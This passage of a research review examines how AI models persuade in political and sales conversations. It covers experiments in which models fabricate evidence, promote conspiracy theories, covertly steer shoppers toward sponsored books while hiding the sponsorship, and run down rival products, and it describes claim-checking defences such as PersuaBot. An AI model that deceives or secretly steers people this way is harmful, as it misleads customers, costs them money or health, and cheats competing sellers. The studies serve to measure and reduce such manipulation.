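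Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its *information density*. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts, which recommended techniques such as storytelling, moral appeals or presenting facts and evidence. The prompt that asked for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in information density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

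But the same changes often made the models less accurate. When prompted for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of its claims were accurate instead of 78%. The table shows four other comparisons, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
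| Reward model chooses each reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model was a second language model trained to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles the selection by buyers in El and Zou's experiment, but it happens during the conversation and doesn't change the persuading model.

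### Running out of true claims

The more persuasive models usually made more claims of every kind, so the first two rows don't show that false claims persuade.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training show the difficulty. They moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of each kind:

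| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conditions | 15.5 | 6.6 |

Inaccurate claims increased about sevenfold and accurate claims more than tripled, but accurate claims make up nearly two thirds of the additional claims. Either kind could have caused most of the persuasion.

About a third of the additional claims were inaccurate, compared with a sixth of claims in the average condition. This would happen if a model used its most reliable facts first and then, when prompted for more, produced figures it had only partly learned or made up. The loss of accuracy would then be a by-product of asking for too many facts. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two rows combine different models and prompts.

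Separating the two effects requires comparing conversations with the same total number of claims. Suppose each true claim adds $b$ points of persuasion and each false one adds $c$. With $T$ true claims and $F$ false ones, the change in opinion is

$$\Delta = a + bT + cF$$

Writing $N = T + F$ for the total number of claims turns this into

$$\Delta = a + bN + (c-b)F$$

The coefficient on $F$ is now the advantage of a false claim over a true one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an equation of this form across their experimental conditions and found no significant positive coefficient in any of the three experiments. This is evidence against a large advantage for false claims, but it can't rule out a small one, because the numbers of true and false claims tend to increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

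The prompt to use fabricated information was meant to test directly whether false claims persuade better, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points over the ordinary prompt for facts. With 20 claims per conversation, that means the model replaces one true claim with a false one in about every two conversations. If a true claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion and a false one twice as much, the replacements would add an average of 0.15 points per conversation, far too little for the experiment to detect.

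Fine-tuning produced a larger change in accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, and judging by the p-value for the change in persuasion (0.230), a loss of persuasion of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. So models can become noticeably more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Training on successful conversations also reduced false claims here, contrary to the selection formula's worst case. That may be because the Llama models were copying better-informed ones. If so, a company that trained an agent on its own past sales wouldn't get the same benefit.

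### Instructing the model to tell the truth

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, changed the instructions much more. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

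In the first two experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the prompt required standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. A language model with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and false claims in the table are those that scored below 40 out of 100.

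| GPT-4o version | People | False claims when arguing for | Change in belief | False claims when arguing against | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 26.5% | +13.6 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | 5.9% | +4.6 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Instructing it to be truthful cut its success at spreading them by roughly two thirds but had no significant effect on its success at refuting them.

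The drop is weaker evidence that lies persuade than it appears, because about half of it has a different cause. In 14.8% of the conversations where the truthful model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against it instead. Those participants' belief fell by 14.4 points. If the remaining conversations had been as persuasive as before, these failures alone would have brought the average down from 11.9 points to about 8.0. The rest of the drop came from conversations where the model did argue for the theory and was less persuasive, though still 64% as persuasive as before.

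The rest of the drop isn't due only to the loss of false claims either. In the second experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. In the third experiment, the corresponding quarter raised it by only 5.1 points. Each group had fewer than 100 people, and the accurate conversations in the second experiment may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them. But the gap suggests that the instruction also made the model slant its arguments less, so a rule that only blocked false sentences might have reduced the effect much less.

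Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining persuasion to paltering, since the model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out their context. A sales agent restricted to true statements could mislead customers in the same way.

The comparison between the second and third experiments also has a weakness that the table does not show. Costello and colleagues recruited the samples separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful model. The average age was about 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. The researchers did not preregister the third experiment, and they call its results exploratory.

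Their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The more persuasive models had lower shares of false claims, at 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a trend, but doubling the share of false claims doesn't guarantee more persuasion. GPT-5.2 mostly refused the task or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was assigned to convince.

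*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested invented statistics on 33 people in 198 interactions about topics such as space tourism and internet access. In debates, GPT-4o-mini moved opinions by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale when told simply to persuade, and by 0.82 points when told to use statistics and to fabricate them if no real ones existed.

The difference of 0.04 points is negligible, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7. No condition was restricted to genuine statistics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using numbers from the effect of inventing them. A third version, in which several copies of the model planned how to tailor fabricated statistics to the person, did best at 1.15 points. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the fabrication, the personal data or the extra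 planning helped.

They also noticed that some of the invented statistics were irrelevant to the listener. In one debate, the model told a supporter of climate reporting rules how much the rules would cost companies. A fabricated number can persuade only if it concerns something the listener cares about, and a sales agent can learn what that is by waiting for the customer's question.

Political scientists have also had people discuss one of four policy issues with either an honest or a dishonest model, but a search found no published results from that experiment. So no available study has randomly assigned people to an honest or a dishonest model, produced a large difference in false claims between the two, and kept everything else the same.

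### Whether listeners notice

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found little sign that people can recognise false claims. If people could, such claims would be a poor sales technique. The study compared language models with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were told to persuade by providing information, and they changed political opinions more than any of the human groups did, beating the debaters by 4.6 points.

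Much of that advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the models made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

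They then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with models and some with people. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have explained more of the variation than the total. Thirteen groups are too few to put much weight on the exact gap, but a more detailed analysis also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

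Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that refuted them, and its arguments as stronger.

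Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't randomly vary honesty, so these findings are associations, but they fit the Levers results well. If listeners can't tell the difference, a false claim should persuade about as well as a true one, and the advantage of lying is that it gives the persuader more claims to make. An honest persuader has to stop when the relevant facts run out or support the other side. That would also explain why the instruction to be truthful weakened arguments for conspiracy theories so much and arguments against them so little.

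### From opinions to purchases

This means honesty should lose a sales agent few sales when the product suits the customer and many when it doesn't. For example, the agent can give a true and persuasive answer to the owner of a one-room flat who asks about battery life. The little commercial evidence available also suggests that honesty makes agents only a little less persuasive on average. Javo scored only slightly lower on SalesLLM with its honesty training than without it, and models that promoted sponsored books to shoppers rarely fabricated anything.

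The average estimate of 0.30 points per claim is a poor guide to the effect of a false claim that decides a sale. In a political conversation, one statistic can often replace another, so a model that gives up a false claim can usually offer a different statistic. But a buyer often has one requirement that the product must meet. If a customer with asthma needs a sealed HEPA filter, no number of true statements about price and running time will replace saying that the product has one. A false claim could therefore be much more persuasive in a shop than in a debate.

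Customers may also be more suspicious than the people in these experiments. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that trials of persuasive models mostly measure short-term changes in attitude and neglect what users believe about the system, including whose interests it serves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model. Someone chatting with a vacuum cleaner shop knows it wants to sell her one, and she can look up the filter in another tab before paying. She has less reason to check what a general assistant tells her if its sponsors are hidden.

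The experiment closest to a purchase was the last study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in which 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more on average than people who had talked about something unrelated, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. The prompt told Claude to share concrete facts about what donations achieve. Facts can evidently change how much people give as well as what they think, but this study had no dishonest condition, so it doesn't show whether lies would have raised more.

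Neither a voter nor a donor usually gets to test what they were told, whereas a buyer takes the product home. Suppose an honest agent sells to a share $p$ of customers and a lying one to a larger share $p'$. The shop earns a margin $m$ on each sale it keeps and loses $k$ on each return. If a fraction $\rho$ of the lying agent's buyers return the product because of the lie, lying is more profitable only if

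$$p'\left[(1-\rho)m - \rho k\right] > pm, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \rho < \left(1-\frac{p}{p'}\right)\frac{m}{m+k}$$

Suppose the lie raises sales from 10% to 12% of customers, the margin is £50 and each return costs £25. The lie then loses money if more than about 11% of buyers return the product because of it. Bad reviews would lower that limit. They could be harsh, because a customer who discovers the lie may end up thinking less of the product than if the agent had never recommended it. Something similar happened in the first experiment when Costello and colleagues had a second model correct the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell to 5.8 points below its level before the participant had heard any argument. But the second model told participants within minutes exactly what was false, and a shop is unlikely to do that.

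Persuasion in a sale also has to last only until the customer pays, whereas in a political campaign it has to last until election day. Among people whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A customer whose enthusiasm fades within the return period may send the product back, though many people won't go to the trouble.

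Returns and bad reviews also make a lie less profitable only if buyers discover it. A customer will notice on the first day if a battery advertised as lasting 40 minutes lasts 20, and she will learn that the 60-day return period was invented if she tries to return the machine after three weeks. She may never find out whether the filter is really a sealed HEPA, because she can't see fine dust and her asthma varies for other reasons. For a lie about the filter, $\rho$ is close to zero, so the formula implies that the lie is profitable even if it adds very little to sales.

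## What happens to buyers

Steering is even harder for a buyer to discover than a lie about a filter. If a shop's assistant talks her out of one vacuum cleaner and into another that works reasonably well, she can't know whether she would have been happier with the first. To measure steering's effect on buyers, researchers need a comparison group that chose from the same products without being steered.

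### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments after registering their predictions. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The books cost $7.40 on average and at most $10, but participants paid nothing and expected to receive their book within a month. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others and should have attracted about 20% of choices without any promotion.

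One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to an AI assistant, which showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. In the plain chat group, the sponsored book came first, but all five kept their catalogue descriptions. In the persuasion group, the model wrote the descriptions itself, and its system prompt told it to make the sponsored book "significantly more attractive" and never to reveal the sponsorship. The labelled group got the same persuasion, plus a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the concealed group, the prompt also told the model to avoid raising suspicion, partly by keeping its descriptions to similar lengths.

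| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Moving from search to chat made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the model to persuade added another 34.4 points, so about a third of the people in the persuasion group chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

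Five models served as the assistant. In the persuasion group, success ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, none of the differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Claude's result is surprising because it recommended the expensive sponsored flight less often than the other new models in Wu and colleagues' flight test. The prompts probably explain much of the contrast. The flight prompts encouraged the model to favour sponsors, while the book prompt ordered it to persuade and added that participants had consented to being deceived. That was true in the experiment, but a shop couldn't honestly say it about its customers, and some models might be less likely to deceive people without that statement.

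### How the assistants sold the books

To find out how the persuasion worked, Salvi and colleagues had three newer models label the tactics in every book description from the three persuasion groups. A tactic counted only if all three models labelled it. The middle column of the table shows how much more often the persuasion group's assistants used each tactic on sponsored books than on the others. The last column shows how strongly each tactic predicted that the customer would choose a sponsored book.

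| Tactic | Sponsored minus other books (points) | Association with success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 | −8.0 (not significant) |
| Linking the book to the customer's tastes | +65 | +11.8 |
| Claims about its reception that the catalogue can't confirm | +43 | +4.3 (not significant) |
| Popularity as a reason to read it | +33 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Claims that the catalogue contradicts | +3 | −16.3 (not significant) |
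| Caveats and warnings | −55 | +20.9 |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 | +18.9 |

The +3 covers only "hard fabrication", Salvi and colleagues' term for claims that the catalogue contradicts, such as an inflated rating. It therefore makes the assistants look more honest than they were. They rarely contradicted the catalogue, but they often added claims it didn't support, for instance that critics consider a book a must-read when the catalogue says nothing about critics. Salvi and colleagues call this embellishment, and it was 43 points more common for sponsored books. By the standard applied to the vacuum cleaner's filter, these are unsupported claims. Some may well be true, since the books are popular and reviews of them were probably in the models' training data.

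The two strongest predictors were ways of putting customers off the other four books. A flat description might say only that a book is "a collection of cosmic horror short stories", which is true but gives nobody a reason to read it. A program that checked only the assistant's claims about the sponsored book would miss this description.

The figures in the last column come from a regression of roughly this form:

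$$P(\text{sponsored book chosen}) = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the share of sponsored descriptions that contain tactic $k$ minus the share of other descriptions that do, with the sign reversed for the two tactics that put customers off. The full equation also adjusts for the group and the model. For caveats, $\Delta_k$ averaged 0.55 in the persuasion group, which gives 0.55 × 20.9 = 11.5 points. The same calculation gives 7.9 points for flat descriptions and 7.7 for links to the customer's tastes. If all three tactics caused the choices they predict, they would account for about 27 of the 34.4 points that persuasion added.

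The experiment randomised the instruction to persuade, but the models chose their tactics as they went along. Suppose a customer asks for a light holiday read, and the sponsored book is the only light one of the five. The assistant accurately warns her that the other four are rather dark, and she picks the sponsored one, as she probably would have anyway. When the sponsored book is a poor match, the assistant has fewer good objections to the others, and the customer has less reason to choose it. Caveats and success would therefore go together even if caveats had no effect.

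The concealed group provides slightly better evidence. When the models were prompted to be subtle, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8 and the gap in personal appeals from 65 to 33, while success fell by 20.5 points. Adjusting for the tactics reduces that fall to 8.8 points. We would expect this if the tactics mattered, but the prompt changed many things at once. Testing whether they matter would require adding caveats to randomly chosen descriptions and comparing buyers' choices.

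### When a summary changes the tone

Even without a sponsor, a model can also change how favourable a product looks by summarising its reviews. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them for products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review, a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. However, the researchers had deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. The test shows that readers tend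 to believe a summary that reverses the review's verdict, but it doesn't show that the average summary makes people more likely to buy.

The average summary may not flatter the product. An earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-3.5's summaries were more favourable than the review in 7.9% of cases and less favourable in 8.1%. Two small Llama models were similarly balanced, and Phi-3-mini made reviews less favourable more than twice as often as it made them more favourable. All four models are small or old. But a shop that tests several summaries and keeps the one that sells best would probably end up choosing flattering errors, just as choosing pitches by buyers' votes can favour embellished ones.

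### Whether customers notice

Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study chose a book, then said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average score in the persuasion group was low, at 17.9%, mainly because only 22.3% of the group reported any bias. Among those who did, an average of 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

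Even in the search group, 11.7% of customers reported bias, though their guesses about which books were sponsored were little better than chance. In the concealed group, 14.6% reported bias, a difference that could be due to chance. Concealment therefore reduced the share of suspicious customers to about the level in an ordinary search, although those in the concealed group who suspected bias still identified the sponsored books 68.0% of the time. Customers seem to be about as bad at noticing steering as listeners in the political experiments were at noticing false claims.

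Labels raised the detection score to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two thirds of people failed to identify the promoted books even with a label beside them. That probably underestimates how many people noticed the promotion, because the survey question was about bias, not promotion. Someone who had read every label could answer "no" and score zero because she didn't regard an open advertisement as bias.

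The choices are stronger evidence against labels. More than half of the labelled group chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the unlabelled group. Allowing for chance, the true effect could range from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. Even a fall of 12.6 points would leave most of the 34.4 points. The comparison is a little weaker because the researchers recruited the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February, rather than randomly dividing participants between them.

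Participants may also have had little reason to act on a label, because the books were free to them and the sponsored ones were on average as good as the rest. Labels might work considerably better for overpriced products such as the sponsored flights, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers, but purchases fell by almost 80% when customers were told at the start that they were talking to a chatbot.

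That result is now mainly of historical interest. Those chatbots made highly structured calls, and few customers were probably used to talking to one. Three quarters of Salvi and colleagues' participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week, and everyone in the chat groups knew they were talking to one. Most of the persuasion group still chose what the assistant promoted. Customers who know that a seller is a machine also may not know who is paying for its recommendations.

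### Software that looks for a sales pitch

Programs might detect sales attempts that customers miss. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, tested several programs on 630 conversations written by a language model. In a third of them the user asked for a recommendation, in another third the assistant brought up a product unasked, and in the rest it sold nothing. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-4 classified 65.4% correctly from definitions alone and 86.4% with one example of each kind.

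A much smaller program, about 400 megabytes, got 78.6% right after training on such conversations. It could run on the customer's phone, so nobody else would have to read her chats. Deol and colleagues also gave the small program's answer to a large Llama model as a hint. This raised Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5%, almost the same as the small program's accuracy alone, so the large model may have added nothing.

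None of these programs would have protected the book buyers. Every participant had asked for a recommendation, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would have labelled the conversations as solicited and not flagged them. The bias was in how the assistant treated the sponsored book compared with the other four. Some of it is easy to measure. In the persuasion group, for example, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. But an outsider who sees one book praised at length can't tell whether a sponsor paid for the praise or the book suits the customer. Salvi and colleagues could tell because they had assigned the sponsorship at random. An auditor of a real shop would need the system prompt or the list of sponsors, and Salvi and colleagues suggest independent auditing of prompts as one remedy.

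### Did the steered buyers lose anything?

Salvi and colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus in exchange for their book, to see how much they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The persuasion group kept theirs slightly more often than the search group, and the data make it unlikely that persuasion lowered the share who did so by more than about 5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models convinced participants and didn't just get them to comply.

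This is only partly reassuring, because the test compares the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the customer would otherwise have chosen. Suppose she would have picked a book worth $5 to her, and the assistant steers her to one worth $3. She would keep either book rather than take a dollar, so the results don't show her $2 loss.

She also decides within minutes of reading a glowing description, before she has read a page of the book. Liang and colleagues' immediate satisfaction ratings had the same weakness. After the experiment, the researchers could not deliver the books and paid participants the retail price instead, so there is no record of whether anyone enjoyed the book they chose.

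The researchers then told participants about the sponsorship, named the sponsored books and offered the exchange again. In the persuasion group, about 17% of the people who had kept their book took the dollar (26 of roughly 152), compared with 8% in the search group (10 of about 133). A few people in each group switched the other way, so the net changes in the table are smaller.

Some of these reversals probably reflect regret about choosing a worse book. But participants had also just learned that the experiment had deceived them, which alone could have put some of them off. Even in the plain chat group, where the assistant had not argued for any book, the share who kept theirs fell by 3.2 points. The difference between that and the persuasion group's 5.2-point fall could be due to chance.

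Most people stood by their choice. Whether the others were harmed depends partly on what counts as harm. A reader who feels tricked might give up a book she would have enjoyed because she objects to how she came to choose it.

### A chatbot in a real shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with customers spending their own money. In September and October 2023, a large cross-border shopping platform randomly divided 44,614 customers who had a question before buying. Two thirds could ask an AI chatbot, and the rest received an automatic message saying that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group, while returns rose no faster and ratings were no worse.

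The comparison is between a chatbot and no help at all, so it doesn't show that a chatbot sells better than a person, or that a persuasive chatbot sells better than a neutral one. Much of the gain may have come from answering questions that would otherwise have stopped a sale, such as whether a plug fits. In the platform's experiments generally, more people bought something, but the average purchase was about the same size. Better information would produce this pattern, but persuasion could too, and Fang and colleagues say they can't separate the two. The platform withheld the chat transcripts for privacy reasons, so nobody outside it can check whether the chatbot's answers were true.

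Judging by their purchases, new and infrequent customers benefited most from the AI tools. They had the most to learn about the platform, but they may also have been the easiest to persuade.

The findings on returns and ratings are the best sign that the extra purchases were not mistakes, but they rest on only around 3,100 buyers, about 7% of the customers. If buyers normally return 5% of purchases, chance alone could move the difference between the groups by about 1.7 percentage points either way, so a rise from 5% to 6.5% could go unnoticed. Two of the authors consulted for the platform during the project and a third worked for it. Such ties are how researchers get access to this kind of data, but they are also a reason to want a replication elsewhere.

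### Kinds of harm

Complaints can provide evidence of harm outside experiments, but customers complain only about harms they notice. A traveller whose airline refuses a refund that its chatbot described knows what went wrong, and one such dispute reached a Canadian tribunal. A customer who doesn't realise that an assistant steered her towards a different book has no reason to complain. A low complaint rate therefore doesn't show that steering is harmless, and the complaints recorded in trials, such as Javo's on 100 shop websites, are better evidence about broken promises than about slanted advice.

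The sponsored flight in Wu and colleagues' test cost about $750 more, so a customer persuaded to buy it could overpay by a lot. But no real customer bought that flight, and the people in the book experiment didn't pay for the books they chose. If a sponsored product cost £10 more than its rivals, and persuasion moved as many buyers as it did in the book experiment, the average customer would spend £3.44 more. That estimate is probably too high, because the higher price would put some people off. Finding out how many would require an experiment in which people talk to a persuasive model and then spend their own money on products with different prices.

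A buyer who gets a poor fit is worse off by the difference between what she got and what she would have chosen. That difference is usually small with five well-liked books on the same subject, but it would be larger for a mattress or a pension. Salvi and colleagues list the single type of product and the single session among their study's main limitations. A regular customer might learn to distrust an assistant whose suggestions keep disappointing her, or come to rely on it more. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and a real buyer would be more likely to look up a mattress than a $7 novel.

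False claims about health or money are the most dangerous, but the experiments on buyers provide the least evidence about them. The buyer with asthma might get worse without ever suspecting the filter, and someone who takes a payday loan on an assistant's advice may spend months repaying it. Researchers can't ethically give people false health claims to see who falls ill. They can safely measure how often models make such claims and how often people believe them, but these measurements don't show how many people are hurt. Estimating that number would require case reports that record what the assistant said, and a doctor treating an asthma attack is unlikely to ask about a conversation with a shop's AI assistant.

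Lost time is a smaller harm but probably a common one. A customer who relies on an invented 60-day return period may have to pack up the machine, argue with the shop and start looking again. The chat itself may save time. Participants in all four chat groups, including those the assistant was steering, rated the experience higher than participants who searched. None of the studies above measured how much time buyers later spent correcting a bad purchase.

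The book experiment directly measured the harm to competing sellers. In the plain chat group, the four unsponsored books in each set of five attracted 73.2% of choices, or 18.3% each. With persuasion, they attracted 38.8%, or 9.7% each. The average unsponsored book therefore lost almost half its sales. When the persuasion was concealed, it lost about a fifth. Their writers had no way of knowing that an assistant was describing their work in one dull sentence. If they found out, their simplest defence would be to pay for sponsorship too. Once every seller pays, the advantages largely cancel out, but the fees remain, and customers may cover them through higher prices.

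## Checking claims against product data before they are sent

Few buyers notice slanted recommendations, and some false claims are never discovered, so a shop that relies on complaints will catch few of these problems. It can catch more by checking each reply before the customer reads it.

### What retrieval leaves to the model

The usual starting point is retrieval, which gives the model the relevant catalogue entries. This removes errors that come from not knowing the catalogue, because a model that is given the price can use it instead of guessing. When nobody supplies or checks the facts, the model can invent them. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, describes a property company in New South Wales that published a listing written by ChatGPT praising two nearby schools that don't exist.

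But the model can still add to the data it receives. When the buyer with asthma asks about the filter, the search returns the vacuum cleaner's record, which doesn't mention one. The model still has to reply, and it may say the machine has a HEPA filter because its training data presumably described many vacuum cleaners that do. Search software also tends to return the closest match even when no entry answers the question. If that match is a more expensive machine in the same range, the agent may accurately describe the wrong product.

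Checking claims against retrieved documents worked less reliably when simulated users resisted persuasion. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) tested WikiChat, an earlier chatbot that retrieves documents and deletes unsupported claims from its own draft. It tried to persuade simulated people to donate to Save the Children, visit Japan or look after their health. WikiChat's claims were better supported than those of the same model without retrieval in all six comparisons with "soft" users, who were open to persuasion, but in only three of six with "tough" users. When Llama 3 recommended travel to tough users, the share of supported claims fell from 80.5% without retrieval to 66.8% with it.

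Furumai and colleagues think the model had too few facts for a persuasive answer, so it made up others. Each Llama 3 percentage rests on only about 100 claims, so some of the drop may be chance. Still, the drop is what we would expect if invented facts are most useful for answering objections.

Asking the model to check its own reply without the product record is less reliable than checking the reply against it. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tested self-checking on statements in which a model had swapped one fact for another, such as Ireland for Scotland as someone's birthplace. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23% of the false statements when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first. Newer models probably have more general knowledge about birthplaces, but no model's general knowledge includes this shop's 14-day return period.

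### PersuaBot step by step

Furumai and colleagues built PersuaBot to replace invented claims with real facts. In their example, a chatbot raising money for Save the Children makes up a story about the charity rescuing a girl called Maria from poverty. Deleting the story would make the message true but less moving. PersuaBot instead searches for a real story about one child, so that the passage still serves its purpose.

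1. The model drafts a reply without any checks.
2. A second prompt splits the draft into parts and labels the persuasive strategy of each, such as "acknowledge user feelings". The model invents the labels, so nobody has to list the strategies in advance.
3. The program breaks each part into claims, searches a set of documents for evidence and has the model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. It skips parts that make no factual claim.
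4. For each part that fails, the model writes a search query based on the strategy as well as the text. It searches for an inspiring story of a child the charity saved, since a search for Maria would find nothing useful.
5. If the search finds no answer, the program drops that strategy and reports the missing information to the developer.
6. A final prompt rewrites the whole reply, using the remaining strategies and the retrieved facts. It also receives facts from a separate module that looks up whatever the user asked.

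In the example, the final message replaces Maria with Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen whom the charity helped get treatment.

Suppose the vacuum-cleaner agent drafts this reply: "It gives a beautifully gentle clean. Yes, it has a sealed HEPA filter. Try it for 60 days and return it for a full refund if it affects your chest." PersuaBot might handle it as follows.

| Part of the draft | Strategy | Check | Search query | Outcome |
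|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle clean | Create a pleasant image | Skipped as opinion | None | Stays |
| Sealed HEPA filter | Reassure her about asthma | No support | Features that help people with asthma | Nothing in the record, so the strategy goes |
| 60 days to return it | Reduce the risk of buying | Contradicted | Return policy for this machine | 14 days |

The rewriting prompt instructs the model to say it isn't sure when it lacks the facts to answer a question. The new reply could be: "It gives a beautifully gentle clean. I'm not sure whether it has a HEPA filter, but you can return it within 14 days." This is much better, although the embellishment about the "beautifully gentle clean" remains.

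The second row could easily turn out worse. If the shop's website has a buying guide, the search about asthma will probably return the sentence about HEPA filters trapping very fine dust. That sentence is true and suits the strategy, so the rewritten reply may well include it. PersuaBot would then have replaced a fabrication with the misleading answer from the third turn of the original conversation. Restricting the search to this machine's record would prevent that, but it would also exclude useful general advice.

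The report to the developer may be the most valuable output, because it shows the shop what it needs to find out about the filter. Furumai and colleagues used one such report to add material about the charity's work on gender equality. But step 4 searches only for facts that would help persuade, so a shop that relied on these reports would gradually add missing selling points while learning little about which warnings it lacked.

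### PersuaBot's results

The table shows the share of claims that human annotators found supported in conversations with tough users.

| Model and task | No retrieval | WikiChat | PersuaBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, donations | 64.4% | 83.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5, travel | 84.9% | 83.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-3.5, health | 81.9% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3, donations | 89.2% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
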